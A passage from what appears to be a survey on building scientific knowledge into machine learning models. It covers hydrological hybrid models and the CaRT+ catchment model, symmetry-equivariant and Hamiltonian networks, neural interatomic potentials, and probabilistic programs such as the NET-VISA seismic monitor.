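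Three hybrids with different structures matched independent soil moisture data about equally well, though none had been given those data. The median correlation with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions, was 0.86 for the soil store of the SHM hybrid, 0.82 for the single-bucket hybrid and 0.85 for the NonSense hybrid. Any store that fills with rain and empties by evaporation will tend to follow soil moisture, whatever its place in the model, so this kind of agreement, which defenders of hybrids often cite, is weak evidence for a particular structure. Earlier researchers had also extracted soil moisture from a pure LSTM's memory cells, with a correlation of 0.90, although this required some soil moisture data for training.

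The one visible effect of the hand-written part was to make the worst cases worse. The SHM hybrid had a negative NSE in 44 of 669 catchments, compared with 3 for the pure LSTM. Most of the 44 were also among the worst catchments for SHM alone. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect the cause is faulty input data, which a hybrid that conserves water cannot correct.

### How much a written part helps the network

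If accuracy can't show whether a written structure is any good, one alternative is to measure how much the network's internal state has to vary, as Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) proposed in *When physics gets in the way*. If the written equations were perfect, the network would only need to output the same correct parameters every day, and its state would hardly change. It would have to keep adjusting the parameters to compensate for wrong equations.

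They record the values that the LSTM's cells output each day, known as its hidden state. With 64 cells, each day is a point in a 64-dimensional space, and several years of days form a cloud. They measure how spread out the cloud is by its entropy,

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

where p is the density of points, which they estimate from the distances between near neighbours. Lower entropy means less variation. A pure LSTM with the same number of cells provides the reference. If the hybrid's entropy is below the reference, the written part has made the network's task easier, and if it is above, harder. They had first tried the entropy of the parameters themselves, but this gave misleading rankings for models with different numbers of parameters.

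To check the idea, they generated artificial flows from one bucket with the outflow law Q = S^β/k, where β was 1.2 and k was 24. A hybrid with this law recovered the true values and kept them almost constant. They also built a hybrid with the simpler law Q = S/k and an overflow. To reproduce the true flow below the overflow level, its k would have to equal 24/S^0.2, which is about 15 when S is 10 and less than 10 when S is 100. The network did lower k at high flow and raise it at low flow. Both hybrids fitted the flow almost perfectly, but only the one with the right law had lower entropy than the pure LSTM. When the written part had the right law plus an unnecessary threshold, the network set the threshold to zero.

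On the real British catchments, the written structures mostly made the task harder. The pure LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of them. Its median entropy was −151 (entropy can be negative for continuous quantities), compared with −128 for the NonSense hybrid, −113 for SHM and −111 for the single bucket. SHM, the structure a hydrologist would choose, had the lowest entropy in 8 of the 671 catchments.

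The good result for NonSense also shows a weakness of the measure. In one catchment that Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined closely, the network kept the soil store's capacity almost equal to its contents, so that any new water ran straight through. It also held the groundwater store nearly level, which left roughly one bucket with a delay. Low entropy can therefore mean that the written structure is right or that it is easy to bypass, and telling which requires looking at the parameters over time. The paper acknowledges a further problem with the comparison across all catchments. The models were not equally accurate, so some differences in entropy may reflect how well each one predicted.

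Modellers can limit the compensation by giving the network less control or by penalising the size of the learned part, but either method leaves more of the written part's errors uncorrected. When the network could change only β in SHM and the other seven parameters stayed constant, the hybrid was slightly more accurate than SHM alone but much less accurate than the full hybrid. Its entropy was also higher, because the network had to correct every fault through one parameter.

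### A written model that matches the networks

In November 2026, Xilin Xia of the University of Birmingham published a model that uses written equations and constant parameters and matches single LSTMs. Early that year, it was still reasonable to think that written structure could at best do no harm in this field. Xia began with three laws that any catchment model should obey.

The first is conservation, which means that water leaving one store must enter another or cross the catchment's boundary. The second is dissipation, which means that water flows from higher potential to lower and loses energy on the way. Dissipation rules out part of the established model GR4J, which lets a store draw in more water from outside as it fills.

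The third law, aggregation, describes what happens when a model treats varied land as a single store. Suppose drainage grows with the fifth power of wetness, and a catchment has two equal patches, one 20% wetter than average and one 20% drier. Together they release (1.2⁵ + 0.8⁵)/2 = 1.41 times as much water as two average patches. A model that applies the same formula to the average wetness misses this extra 41%. The unevenness depends on past weather, so the model needs a few extra variables that track recent conditions but don't represent stored water. Xia derives the form these corrections can take and allows four kinds of change to a model: splitting a store, adding a connection, changing the form of a flow law, or letting a coefficient vary with the weather or with one of the extra variables.

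Xia's starting model, CaRT, had three main stores, a snow store and 11 parameters per catchment. Xia then improved it in repeated rounds, each time looking for a pattern in the errors, taking a possible explanation from the hydrological literature, writing it as an equation that the laws allowed, and retraining the model several times. Xia kept a change if it improved predictions on a set of development years, either overall or for some types of catchment without an overall loss. For example, CaRT predicted too little flow in spring and too much in autumn in rain-fed American catchments. The errors followed the growth and loss of leaves, so Xia added a variable for plant activity that lags behind temperature and changes the demand for water.

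The AI agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, carried out the loop. They could turn an observed error into a trained candidate model within hours, which allowed many more attempts. Xia instructed the agents and guided the search throughout, often using hydrological knowledge to redirect them.

The final model, CaRT+, has 14 state variables. Eleven are stores of water, and the other three represent hillslope wetness, surface wetness and plant activity. The model has 35 parameters per catchment and seven constants that all catchments in a dataset share. A neural network still sets the 35 parameters from properties such as soil and climate, but only once for each catchment, so it can't compensate for a wrong equation by changing the parameters from day to day, as the networks in the earlier hybrids did.

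Xia trained every model on data from 1989–2008 and tested it on data from 2011–2019. The comparison included a standard LSTM and an entity-aware LSTM, in which the fixed properties of a catchment control what enters the memory cells. The table gives median scores for catchments with flow records in the training years.

| Model | Britain (602) | United States (593) | Australia (505) |
|---|---|---|---|
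| HBV, constant parameters | 0.825 | 0.690 | 0.707 |
| HBV hybrid, after Feng | 0.832 | 0.713 | 0.748 |
| CaRT | 0.845 | 0.723 | 0.750 |
| CaRT+ | 0.863 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| LSTM | 0.869 | 0.751 | 0.762 |
| Entity-aware LSTM | 0.862 | 0.754 | 0.753 |

The Australian result is the most persuasive because Xia added those catchments only after the equations were final. But the parameters came from Australian data, so the result tests whether the same equations could describe rivers in a drier climate. The British test is slightly weaker because Xia adopted the snow store there after seeing results for the test years, and only then confirmed it on the development years.

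The networks regain the lead when researchers average several copies trained from different random starting points. With three copies of each model, the standard LSTM led CaRT+ by 0.011 in the median British catchment, 0.012 in the American and 0.010 in the Australian. The entity-aware LSTM led by 0.003 in Britain and 0.008 in the United States, and was about level in Australia. Averaging removes errors that differ from copy to copy, and the copies of CaRT+ differed only about a quarter as much as those of the standard LSTM. Averaging therefore had less error to remove from CaRT+, as one would expect if less of the written model's error came from estimation.

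### What happened to the ceiling

Xia's result suggests that the earlier gap between written models and networks came from structural errors in particular models rather than a limit on what people could write. Every process in CaRT+ had already appeared in the literature, one of them as early as 1933, and the older models had received the same inputs. Modelers had lacked a way to combine the processes correctly at the scale of a whole catchment. The value of b in the crossover formula, when measured for today's best written model, can therefore fall when somebody writes a better one.

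But CaRT+ drew on data as well as theory. The LSTMs had shown that better predictions were possible from the same inputs, and errors in over a thousand catchments showed Xia where the equations were failing. Selecting equations by their scores on real rivers is a way of learning from data, even if the result is readable. Before the refinements, CaRT was 0.012 to 0.028 behind the standard LSTM. CaRT+ had also been through many rounds of repair, while the two networks it was compared with were fairly standard and might have improved with similar effort.

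The score also does not establish that each written process is real. Xia removed the refinements in five groups and retrained the model each time. In the United States, the changes to evaporation contributed 0.015 of the 0.031 gain over CaRT. In Britain, the largest contribution, 0.006 out of 0.015, came from the changes to quick runoff. Two groups, one for snowmelt and one for exchanges of water with the surroundings, made almost no difference to the median in either country. But the water-exchange group was essential at Costa Beck, an English stream that carries more water than falls on its catchment, where the NSE was 0.33 with the group and −4.2 without it. Xia notes that checking the processes would require separate measurements of soil moisture, groundwater and evaporation.

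CaRT+ is weaker on rivers with no flow record. Xia withheld about 10% of the catchments from training and predicted their flow from their properties alone. CaRT+ did as well as the networks in Britain, but it scored 0.674 in the United States against 0.719 for the standard LSTM, and 0.614 in Australia against 0.692. The worst failures were in places where most of the rain never reaches the gauge. At Castle Creek in South Dakota, water drains into an aquifer, but the catchment's listed properties don't show this. Water is still conserved there, but CaRT+ underestimated the loss to the aquifer, so it sent too much water down the river and predicted 2.7 times the real flow, compared with 1.5 times for the LSTM.

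Part of the weakness comes from using a single set of parameters for a river without records. Xia altered each catchment's listed properties at random 32 times, ran the model on each version and averaged the predicted flows. With fairly large alterations, the American score rose to 0.704 and the Australian score to 0.708. The same method worsened predictions for rivers with records, where the data had already constrained the parameters well.

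### Floods, droughts and a warmer climate

The main remaining argument for writing physical structure into a model is that the model should then predict better in conditions outside its training data. Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored*, write that deep learning in hydrology is still weak on extreme events and unfamiliar conditions, and that hybrid models are often proposed as a remedy.

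There is some evidence that physical structure helps models predict floods. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) found that hybrids and LSTMs performed similarly in most cases, but that the hybrids had slightly lower errors in the most extreme events and could produce higher peaks. This may be because an LSTM's hidden values always lie between −1 and 1, so after training, a simple output layer cannot predict flows above a fixed maximum, however much rain falls, whereas a bucket keeps releasing more water as it fills. However, Frame and colleagues cite other work in which LSTMs extrapolated well to extreme events.

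Results from droughts give less support. Xia looked separately at the driest test years in Australia, mostly 2018 and 2019. In the median catchment, HBV predicted about 2.5 times the observed flow, the HBV hybrid 1.5 times and CaRT 1.6 times. CaRT+ predicted 1.17 times the observed flow, but the standard LSTM predicted 1.07 times and had an NSE 0.036 higher than CaRT+. The entity-aware LSTM overestimated flow by a third. Accuracy in drought depended on a model's particular equations or design, and the older written models did worst.

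Accuracy in a warmer climate is harder to test, as the treatment of snow shows. CaRT used a standard law in which melting increases in proportion to the temperature above freezing. Its predicted spring flow changed more with warming than the flow of real rivers did, because sunlight supplies much of the energy for melting and doesn't increase in proportion to the air temperature. Xia added a term for sunlight, but removing it changed the median American score by only 0.0002. A law that exaggerates the effect of warming can therefore fit the present climate almost exactly as well as a better one.

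Xia also cautions that the averaged laws in CaRT+ depend on the climate of the training years, since a lasting change in climate would alter how water is distributed within a catchment. The Australian test showed that the equations can work in a drier place once their parameters are refitted, but there are no flow records for refitting them to a future climate.

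## Physical laws and symmetries built into neural networks

In hydrology, the laws people write down are mostly approximations. Some laws of mechanics and chemistry are exact for practical purposes, so writing them into a model is more likely to help. For example, when a molecule rotates in empty space, the forces on its atoms rotate with it and don't otherwise change. Such a law has no structural error, so b is zero in the crossover formula, and a flexible model should never overtake one that has the law built in. Some flexible models have done so anyway. Building a law into a neural network can make the network slower or harder to train, or bring in other assumptions that are false.

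### Three ways to write a law into a network

Designers can build a symmetry into the architecture, so that no setting of the weights can break it. A network f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in some set (such as all rotations) and every input x,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Suppose a network predicts a force of 2 units pointing east on an atom. If the whole molecule makes a quarter turn anticlockwise, an equivariant network is guaranteed to predict 2 units pointing north, while an ordinary network has to learn this from examples and may be slightly off. The simplest way to guarantee the property is to give the network only the distances and angles between atoms, which rotation doesn't change, and to compute the forces from the energy it predicts. More elaborate networks carry internal features that rotate with the molecule. A feature of order 0 is a plain number, a feature of order 1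 is an arrow, and features of higher order describe finer angular patterns but take more computation.

A Hamiltonian network conserves a quantity. It takes positions q and momenta p and outputs a single number H, which plays the part of the energy. The slopes of H then determine the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, H = p²/2m + kq²/2, and Hamilton's equations give dq/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −kq. The rate of change of H is (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is always zero, so the model conserves H whatever its weights are.

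A physics-informed network only pays a penalty for breaking a law. Take the equation ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, which carries a pattern u along at speed β without changing its shape. The network outputs u for any place and time, and training minimises

loss = (average squared error on known values of u) + λ × (average of (∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x)²)

*Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan et al., 2021) tested such networks on this equation. They solved it well at low speeds, but at higher speeds the relative error approached 100%, even though the equation was correct and the network was large enough to represent the solution. The penalty had made the loss very hard to minimise. Starting training at a low speed and raising it gradually reduced the error by one to two orders of magnitude. The crossover formula has no term for this kind of failure because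 it assumes that fitting always finds the best parameters.

### Which part of a Hamiltonian network helps

Hamiltonian networks forecast simulated pendulums much better than a neural ODE, a plain network that outputs all the rates of change directly. Researchers usually attributed this to energy conservation. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) separately tested each of the assumptions that a Hamiltonian network combines. Their main test systems were simulated chains of pendulums and pendulums made of springs, in which energy stays exactly constant. The test forecasts ran 20 times as long as the stretches of motion used for training.

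At the same forecast error, the Hamiltonian networks conserved the real energy no better than the plain ones. They conserve the Hamiltonian, H, that they learned, but training fits only the slopes of H, and small errors in the slopes can add up to a large error in H. Gruver and colleagues then penalised a plain network for departing from the Hamiltonian form. The penalty brought the network close to that form, but its forecasts hardly improved.

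Most of the advantage came from a much simpler assumption:

dq/dt = v

dv/dt = A(q, v)

Velocity is the rate of change of position, so the network only has to learn the acceleration A. With this change, the plain network matched the Hamiltonian one on many of the systems. The Hamiltonian network still did better where joint angles described the motion, because the energy in those systems has a much shorter formula than the accelerations and is easier to learn. The unmodified plain network did best on two other systems, a magnetic pendulum and a rotor.

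Gruver and colleagues also trained the networks on robots simulated in MuJoCo, where motors add energy and feet hit the floor. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than the plain ones on every robot and had trouble fitting even the training data. The networks with dq/dt = v built in did best. That equation is nearly a definition, so it stays true when a motor runs or a foot lands, whereas the energy of a robot's body is constant only if nothing outside adds or removes any.

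### Symmetry with more data and computing power

The usual argument against building in a symmetry is that a network can learn it from enough data. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a transformer equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. Each network received the shapes of simulated falling and colliding objects, along with their positions at two moments, and predicted their positions at the next moment. Gravity would normally break the rotational symmetry, but the researchers restored it by making gravity's direction an input that rotates with the scene.

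With C operations of training, the best test errors followed these fitted curves:

standard: 1.03/C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236

Over the range that Brehmer and colleagues tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant network had about half the error of the standard one. If extended, the fitted curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to say whether they meet at all. The practical advantage is also smaller than the curves suggest, because networks with the same nominal number of operations could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant ones used the hardware less efficiently. On the fitted curve, ten times more computing cuts the standard network's error by a factor of 1.85, nearly enough to match the equivariant network.

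The equivariant network's lead grew when there were few distinct examples. Training the standard network on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples closed that gap, given thousands of passes through the data. The copies made no difference when examples were so plentiful that the network saw each one only once. Both networks also had a hand-written rule that solid objects keep their shape, which had improved accuracy substantially in early trials.

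Many real systems are only approximately symmetric. Smoke might rise in the same way everywhere in a room except near a heater. Rui Wang, Robin Walters and Rose Yu (2022), in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, let the filter that a network applies to its input vary from place to place:

filter at x = c₁(x)w₁ + c₂(x)w₂ + …

The symmetry is exact if the coefficients c are the same everywhere, but training can make them differ. These networks predicted simulated smoke and measurements of real jet flows better than networks with exact symmetry or no symmetry.

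### AlphaFold drops its geometry

The best-known case of developers removing built-in geometry is in protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2021) predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its final stage treats each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, and compares these bodies in a way that doesn't depend on how the whole protein is rotated. Training also penalised impossible bonds and overlapping atoms.

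AlphaFold 3 (2024), which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, dropped AlphaFold 2's rigid bodies and most of its penalties. It starts from random atom positions and repeatedly refines the raw coordinates, and it learns about rotation from randomly rotated examples. Its developers explained that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's final stage had reduced accuracy only slightly, and that rigid bodies would have been cumbersome to use for every kind of molecule.

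The new design predicts how proteins bind to other molecules much more accurately, but it sometimes breaks rules of chemistry. On a standard test with drug-like molecules, 4.4% of its predictions had the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one, even though the input specified the correct form. It also occasionally places atoms on top of one another, which is physically impossible.

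In 2025, researchers at Apple went further with SimpleFold, which uses general-purpose transformer layers throughout and comes close to leading folding models on standard tests. They trained it on about nine million structures, most of them predicted by earlier models, so it may have learned geometry that people had built into those models.

### Forces between atoms

Researchers have run more controlled comparisons on interatomic potentials, models that give the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. A simulator uses the forces to move the atoms step by step. Calculating the forces with quantum mechanics can take hours or days, while a network trained on the results predicts the forces in a fraction of a second.

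Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules, using each molecule once. In all four, atoms exchange information with their neighbours. The error fell in proportion to C^(−γ), and the exponent γ depended on the design:

| Network | Built-in geometry | γ | Fall in error with ten times more computing |
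|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| MC-EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Rotating features of higher order | 0.403 | 60% |

On these figures, built-in symmetry matters more as computing power grows, contrary to what Sutton's argument would suggest. Penalising the plain network for breaking the symmetry, instead of building the symmetry in, left γ unchanged and took six times as much computation, because each molecule came with five rotated copies. But the four designs differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC has no rotating features but scales better than MC-EGNN, perhaps because each of its messages depends on four atoms. Comparing versions of eSEN is cleaner and also favours symmetry, since raising the highest order from 2 to 4 improved the exponent.

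Researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley reached a different conclusion. Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, decided fact by fact what to build in. Their network, AllScAIP, obeys the rules that shifting or relabelling the atoms changes nothing and that the energies of separate systems add up. Its energy-conserving version also computes forces as the slope of an energy. The network has to learn rotational symmetry and long-range forces from data. Two written aids, which encode the angles and distances between atoms, are optional, so Qu and colleagues could train the network with and without them. These are the errors for the version with 85 million parameters, with energy in meV per atom and force in meV per ångström:

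| Training molecules | Energy, with aids | Energy, without | Force, with aids | Force, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1.16 | 1.25 | 6.88 | 7.55 |
| 102 million | 0.67 | 0.64 | 5.10 | 5.23 |

With more data, the aids no longer helped predict energy and barely helped predict force, and the network ran 3.6 times as fast without them. The network also learned the symmetry almost perfectly. Qu and colleagues rotated 1,000 molecules and compared the predicted forces with the original forces rotated the same way. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two forces point in the same direction, was 0.9999 for the trained network and 0.68 for an untrained one.

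One layer of the design, which lets every atom exchange information with every other, remained valuable at every scale. Without the layer or the aids, the energy error on 102 million molecules was 0.96 instead of 0.64. Many equivariant networks connect atoms only within a fixed distance. Unlike rotational symmetry, the assumption that atoms farther apart don't interact is false. In a test with stretched and compressed molecules, AllScAIP's energy error was 10 meV and a medium-sized eSEN's was 110 meV. Some of the harm that people attribute to built-in symmetry may therefore come from the distance cutoff that often accompanies it.

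Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed still more by giving an ordinary transformer raw coordinates, with no built-in symmetry or list of neighbours. With a billion parameters, it was competitive with eSEN on some measures for the same amount of training computation. They also trained smaller transformers on artificial energies in which each pair of atoms at distance r contributed 1/r^α. The attention between atoms, which measures how much one influences the network's description of another, fell with distance at a rate that approached the true α as data and model size grew. Attention is not a force, so this is only indirect evidence that the network found the law. The paper shares authors with Qu's, so the two are not fully independent.

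Between these extremes, training can encourage a symmetry inside the network. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) trains a transformer so that its internal features change predictably when the molecule rotates. With one million molecules, the energy error was 58 meV per atom, compared with 120 for one that learned from rotated copies of the molecules.

Networks with built-in symmetry still do best on other data. *EquiformerV3* (Liao, Hoffman and colleagues, April 2026) reported the best results so far on two large datasets of catalysts and materials and on a benchmark for discovering materials. Qu and colleagues describe AllScAIP as competitive on the same two datasets but claim the lead only for molecules. EquiformerV3 also fades out the influence of distant atoms smoothly, so the energy doesn't jump when an atom crosses the cutoff.

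Ngo's results and Qu's conflict less than they seem to. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had found transformers unstable to train, so they used a plain and probably weak network as their version without symmetry. Qu and colleagues started from a stronger design and kept several exact laws. Since rotational symmetry is true, the only possible gains from leaving it out are speed and flexibility, which matter more when there are enough molecules for the network to learn the symmetry from.

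### A known equation plus a learned remainder

A symmetry leaves the law of motion itself open. When people know part of that law, a network can learn the rest, as in the river hybrids and the weather model NeuralGCM. To keep the learned term small in their pendulum tests, Yin and colleagues used a method called APHYNITY. In each round of training it minimises

‖f_unknown‖² + λ × (forecast error)

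and then raises λ in proportion to the forecast error that remains. The learned term starts small and grows only as far as the data require. When Yin and colleagues supplied the complete pendulum equation, including friction, the network had almost nothing to add. The score was −8.31, against −8.28 for the equation alone. In two further simulations, of a spreading chemical reaction and a damped wave, the incomplete equation alone did worst, the network alone did better, and the two together did better still.

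Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, repeated the pendulum test with a fixed penalty on the learned term and compared it with other ways of restraining the network:

| Restraint on the network | Error in the pendulum's frequency (×10⁻³) | Forecast error (×10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 9.1 |
| Penalty on its weights | 2.6 | 8.0 |
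| Penalty on the learned term | 0.4 | 43.1 |
| Preference for flat minima | 4.0 | 8.2 |

The last method favours weights that can change slightly without making the fit much worse, on the assumption that a network has to be finely tuned to make up for a wrong physical constant. Penalising the learned term gave the best frequency estimate but by far the worst forecasts. A fixed penalty keeps shrinking the term even when accurate forecasts depend on it. APHYNITY's rising λ is meant to avoid this.

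For a spring whose equation left out a cubic force, the same penalty gave a poor estimate of the stiffness, with an error of 0.187 compared with 0.013 for flat minima. This is probably because the cubic force rises and falls with the linear one, so the fitted stiffness absorbs part of it. Friction on a pendulum is out of phase with the pull of gravity, so the fitted frequency can't absorb it as easily. The smallest remainder is therefore the physical one only when the missing force doesn't resemble the known force.

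Another safeguard is to fix the written part before training the network. Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026) did this for doses of propofol, an anaesthetic, in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*. Their written model came from a study of 24 healthy adults, and they treated a more detailed published model, based on about 1,000 people, as the truth. They used the ages, weights and other characteristics of 12,155 real patients, but trained the networks only on patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index of 30 or less. They then used each model to choose doses.

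The purely learned model made the best choices for patients like those in training, while the hybrid made the best choices for patients who were older or heavier. For patients who were both, the purely learned model did worst, behind even the simple written model. Supporters of written structure would expect this pattern, but the test somewhat favoured them because the written model already had the right general form. Both it and the simulated truth divide the body into three connected compartments.

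In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich combined written equations with a learned network to train a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their simulator used written equations for the rigid body and its contact with the ground. The motors were harder to describe because they act through springs, gears and control software with delays, so the team recorded the robot's legs for less than four minutes and trained a small network to predict each joint's torque from its recent movements. The resulting controller worked on the real robot without further training and ran faster than any earlier controller for ANYmal. Controllers trained with an idealised motor failed. The network learned from torques measured on the robot, so unlike the networks in the river hybrids, it could not compensate for errors in the body's equations.

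### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Qu's and Kreiman's results suggest that networks can learn physics nobody wrote in. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on planets. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits in a large number of solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately in systems it had not seen. A single law produces all of these orbits:

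F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network a little further to output forces, then searched for a formula that matched its answers. The formula they found made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. The network seemed to have learned many separate rules for continuing an orbit, none of which was the law of gravity.

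The training task may explain the contrast with Kreiman's artificial molecules. Kreiman's transformers had to predict an energy that was a sum over pairs of atoms. Vafa's only had to continue a sequence of positions, and a planet's past positions are enough to continue its ellipse without calculating any force. This does no harm for forecasting more orbits of the same kind. But rules fitted to ordinary orbits may fail if someone doubles a planet's mass or sends a spacecraft between two planets, while the written law needs only the new masses and positions.

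## Probabilistic programs and neurosymbolic systems

Vafa's network had to learn its own rules for continuing an orbit. In a probabilistic program, people usually write all the rules for how causes produce observations, while in a neurosymbolic system they often write only a few and have a neural network learn the rest.

### A program run backwards

This short program describes one minute in a region with three seismic stations:

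```
earthquake = true with probability 0.01
for each station:
    if earthquake:  alarm = true with probability 0.8
    otherwise:      alarm = true with probability 0.1
```

Running the program forwards generates simulated minutes, most without an earthquake and some with a false alarm. Inference works backwards from the alarms to the probability of an earthquake. The program produces three alarms and an earthquake with probability 0.01 × 0.8³ = 0.00512, and three alarms without an earthquake with probability 0.99 × 0.1³ = 0.00099. If all three stations raise an alarm, the chance of an earthquake is therefore 0.00512/0.00611, or 84%. If one station stays silent, the same calculation gives 13%. Ignoring the silent station would give 39%.

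Data can set the three probabilities. If analysts have confirmed 200 past earthquakes and a station raised an alarm for 150 of them, its detection probability changes from 0.8 to 0.75. The list of causes and the links between them stay fixed. The program doesn't include storms, for example, so if wind sets off alarms at all three stations at once, it still gives an 84% chance of an earthquake. Fitting it to windy months would raise the false-alarm rate, but the program would still treat false alarms at different stations as independent, and inference would have the usual problems of a wrong model.

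### Listening for nuclear tests

The largest success of this approach is in monitoring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Sensors around the world send data to a centre in Vienna, where software groups the alarms into events and analysts correct the results. According to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013), the older software missed nearly a third of the relevant events, and about half of the events it reported were spurious. Up to 90% of the alarms it received were false.

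NET-VISA extends the small program above to the whole Earth. People wrote that events happen at random at a steady average rate, and that each step up in magnitude makes them ten times rarer. For location, 99.9% of the probability follows a map of past events, and the rest covers the globe evenly so that a test in a quiet place remains possible. Each event can send out 14 kinds of wave, and each wave reaches a station at

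arrival time = event time + travel time + residual

where the travel time comes from a standard seismological model and the residual covers whatever that model gets wrong. The program also describes false alarms, including the extra ones that the tail of a strong wave sets off.

Arora and colleagues estimated from data how often events occur (4.6 an hour), how likely each station is to detect each kind of wave, how large its timing errors are and how often it raises false alarms. The fitting took about an hour and used two and a half months of records, with 8,313 events and 1.16 million arrivals. A station with few records got values close to the average of the others.

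They then tested both systems on a separate week, using the analysts' final list as the truth. The gap in the table is the widest angle around an event with no station that detected it, so a large gap means the data provide little information about where the event was.

| Gap | Events | Found by older software | Found by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 90° | 55 | 100% | 100% |
| 90–180° | 260 | 93.5% | 96.5% |
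| 180–270° | 273 | 59.7% | 88.3% |
| Over 270° | 244 | 48.8% | 77.0% |
| All | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |

NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events without reporting more false ones. The written knowledge helped most where data were scarce, as the crossover formula would suggest, and made no difference when stations surrounded the event. Part of the gain came instead from a restriction in the older software, which did not let the network's auxiliary stations start a new event. Some of NET-VISA's apparent mistakes were real events that the analysts had missed. In the continental United States, the analysts' list contained 3% of the events recorded by a much denser national network, and NET-VISA's contained 14%.

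Some of the assumptions written into NET-VISA were wrong. It treats all depths down to 700 km as equally likely everywhere, and it found 17 of the 31 events deeper than 400 km, while the older software found 20, though 31 events are too few to prove much. It also assumes that events are independent, which is false after a large earthquake. Near the site of Japan's Tohoku earthquake in 2011, aftershocks came at five times the normal rate for the whole planet. NET-VISA still found 862 of the 1,078 events in the first day or so, while the older software found 747, and 98% of the events NET-VISA reported were real. Most of the aftershocks were large enough for many stations to record, so the false assumption probably had little effect on the results.

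A successor, SIGVISA, models the ground motion instead of a list of alarms. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) keeps the physical formulas for a wave's arrival time and strength and adds Gaussian processes that learn how real waves at each station differ from them. Near past events, the learned part predicts the detailed shape of the signal. Where no events have occurred, the model relies on the physical formulas alone, which is essential because the next nuclear test could be anywhere. In the western United States, SIGVISA found three times as many events as earlier systems and reduced the average location error by a factor of four.

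NET-VISA took much longer to enter service than to build. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the treaty organisation's technical working group has approved it as the analysts' new starting point, twelve years after the NET-VISA paper. The approved version uses much more data. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) describe fitting its parameters to five to ten years of records and then leaving them unchanged for a year or longer to make the results more consistent. For aftershocks, Arora and colleagues had instead considered updating the parameters continually.

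Neural networks have improved the step before NET-VISA, in which software picks out wave arrivals from the raw signal. Steinberg and Gaebler, in *Deep learning based phase picking on seismological IMS stations*, trained one on 2.55 million arrivals from the treaty's stations. It did better than versions trained on other data, and it also detected the ground collapse about eight minutes after a North Korean test, along with several false arrivals. Kohler, Dando and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing deep learning for seismic array processing pipelines*, report clear improvements over traditional methods for events in northern Europe. In *Leveraging deep learning in global 24/7 real-time earthquake monitoring*, the US earthquake centre used networks trained on 1.3 million arrivals to feed its existing software for grouping arrivals into events.

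Neural networks can also group arrivals into events. *Improvements to a Graph Neural Network Earthquake Phase Associator* describes one that recovered over 95% of the catalogued events in northern California and increased total detections about fourfold. Grouping arrivals is easier in a region with many nearby stations than across a sparse global network, so this is not yet evidence that a learned system could replace NET-VISA. The neural network also learned first from synthetic data, so some hand-written seismology went into its training through the simulation.

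### Handwritten characters from one example

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, has made the broadest case for models of this kind. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), he, Brenden Lake and others argued that people learn quickly because they build models with three properties. The models are compositional, so a new written character is a new arrangement of familiar strokes. They are causal, so they describe how a pen made the marks as well as what the marks look like. They also draw on experience of related things, which Tenenbaum and his colleagues call learning to learn. For example, someone who knows a few alphabets has a good idea of what strokes to expect in another.

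Their main evidence was Bayesian Program Learning, or BPL, which Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published in 2015. BPL represents each handwritten character as a small program that draws it. People wrote the general form of these programs, specifying that a character consists of strokes, that strokes consist of simpler movements, that each stroke starts somewhere in relation to earlier ones, and that the hand is slightly unsteady. BPL then learned which movements are common and how they usually combine from 964 characters in 30 alphabets, using recordings of the pen's path as well as finished images.

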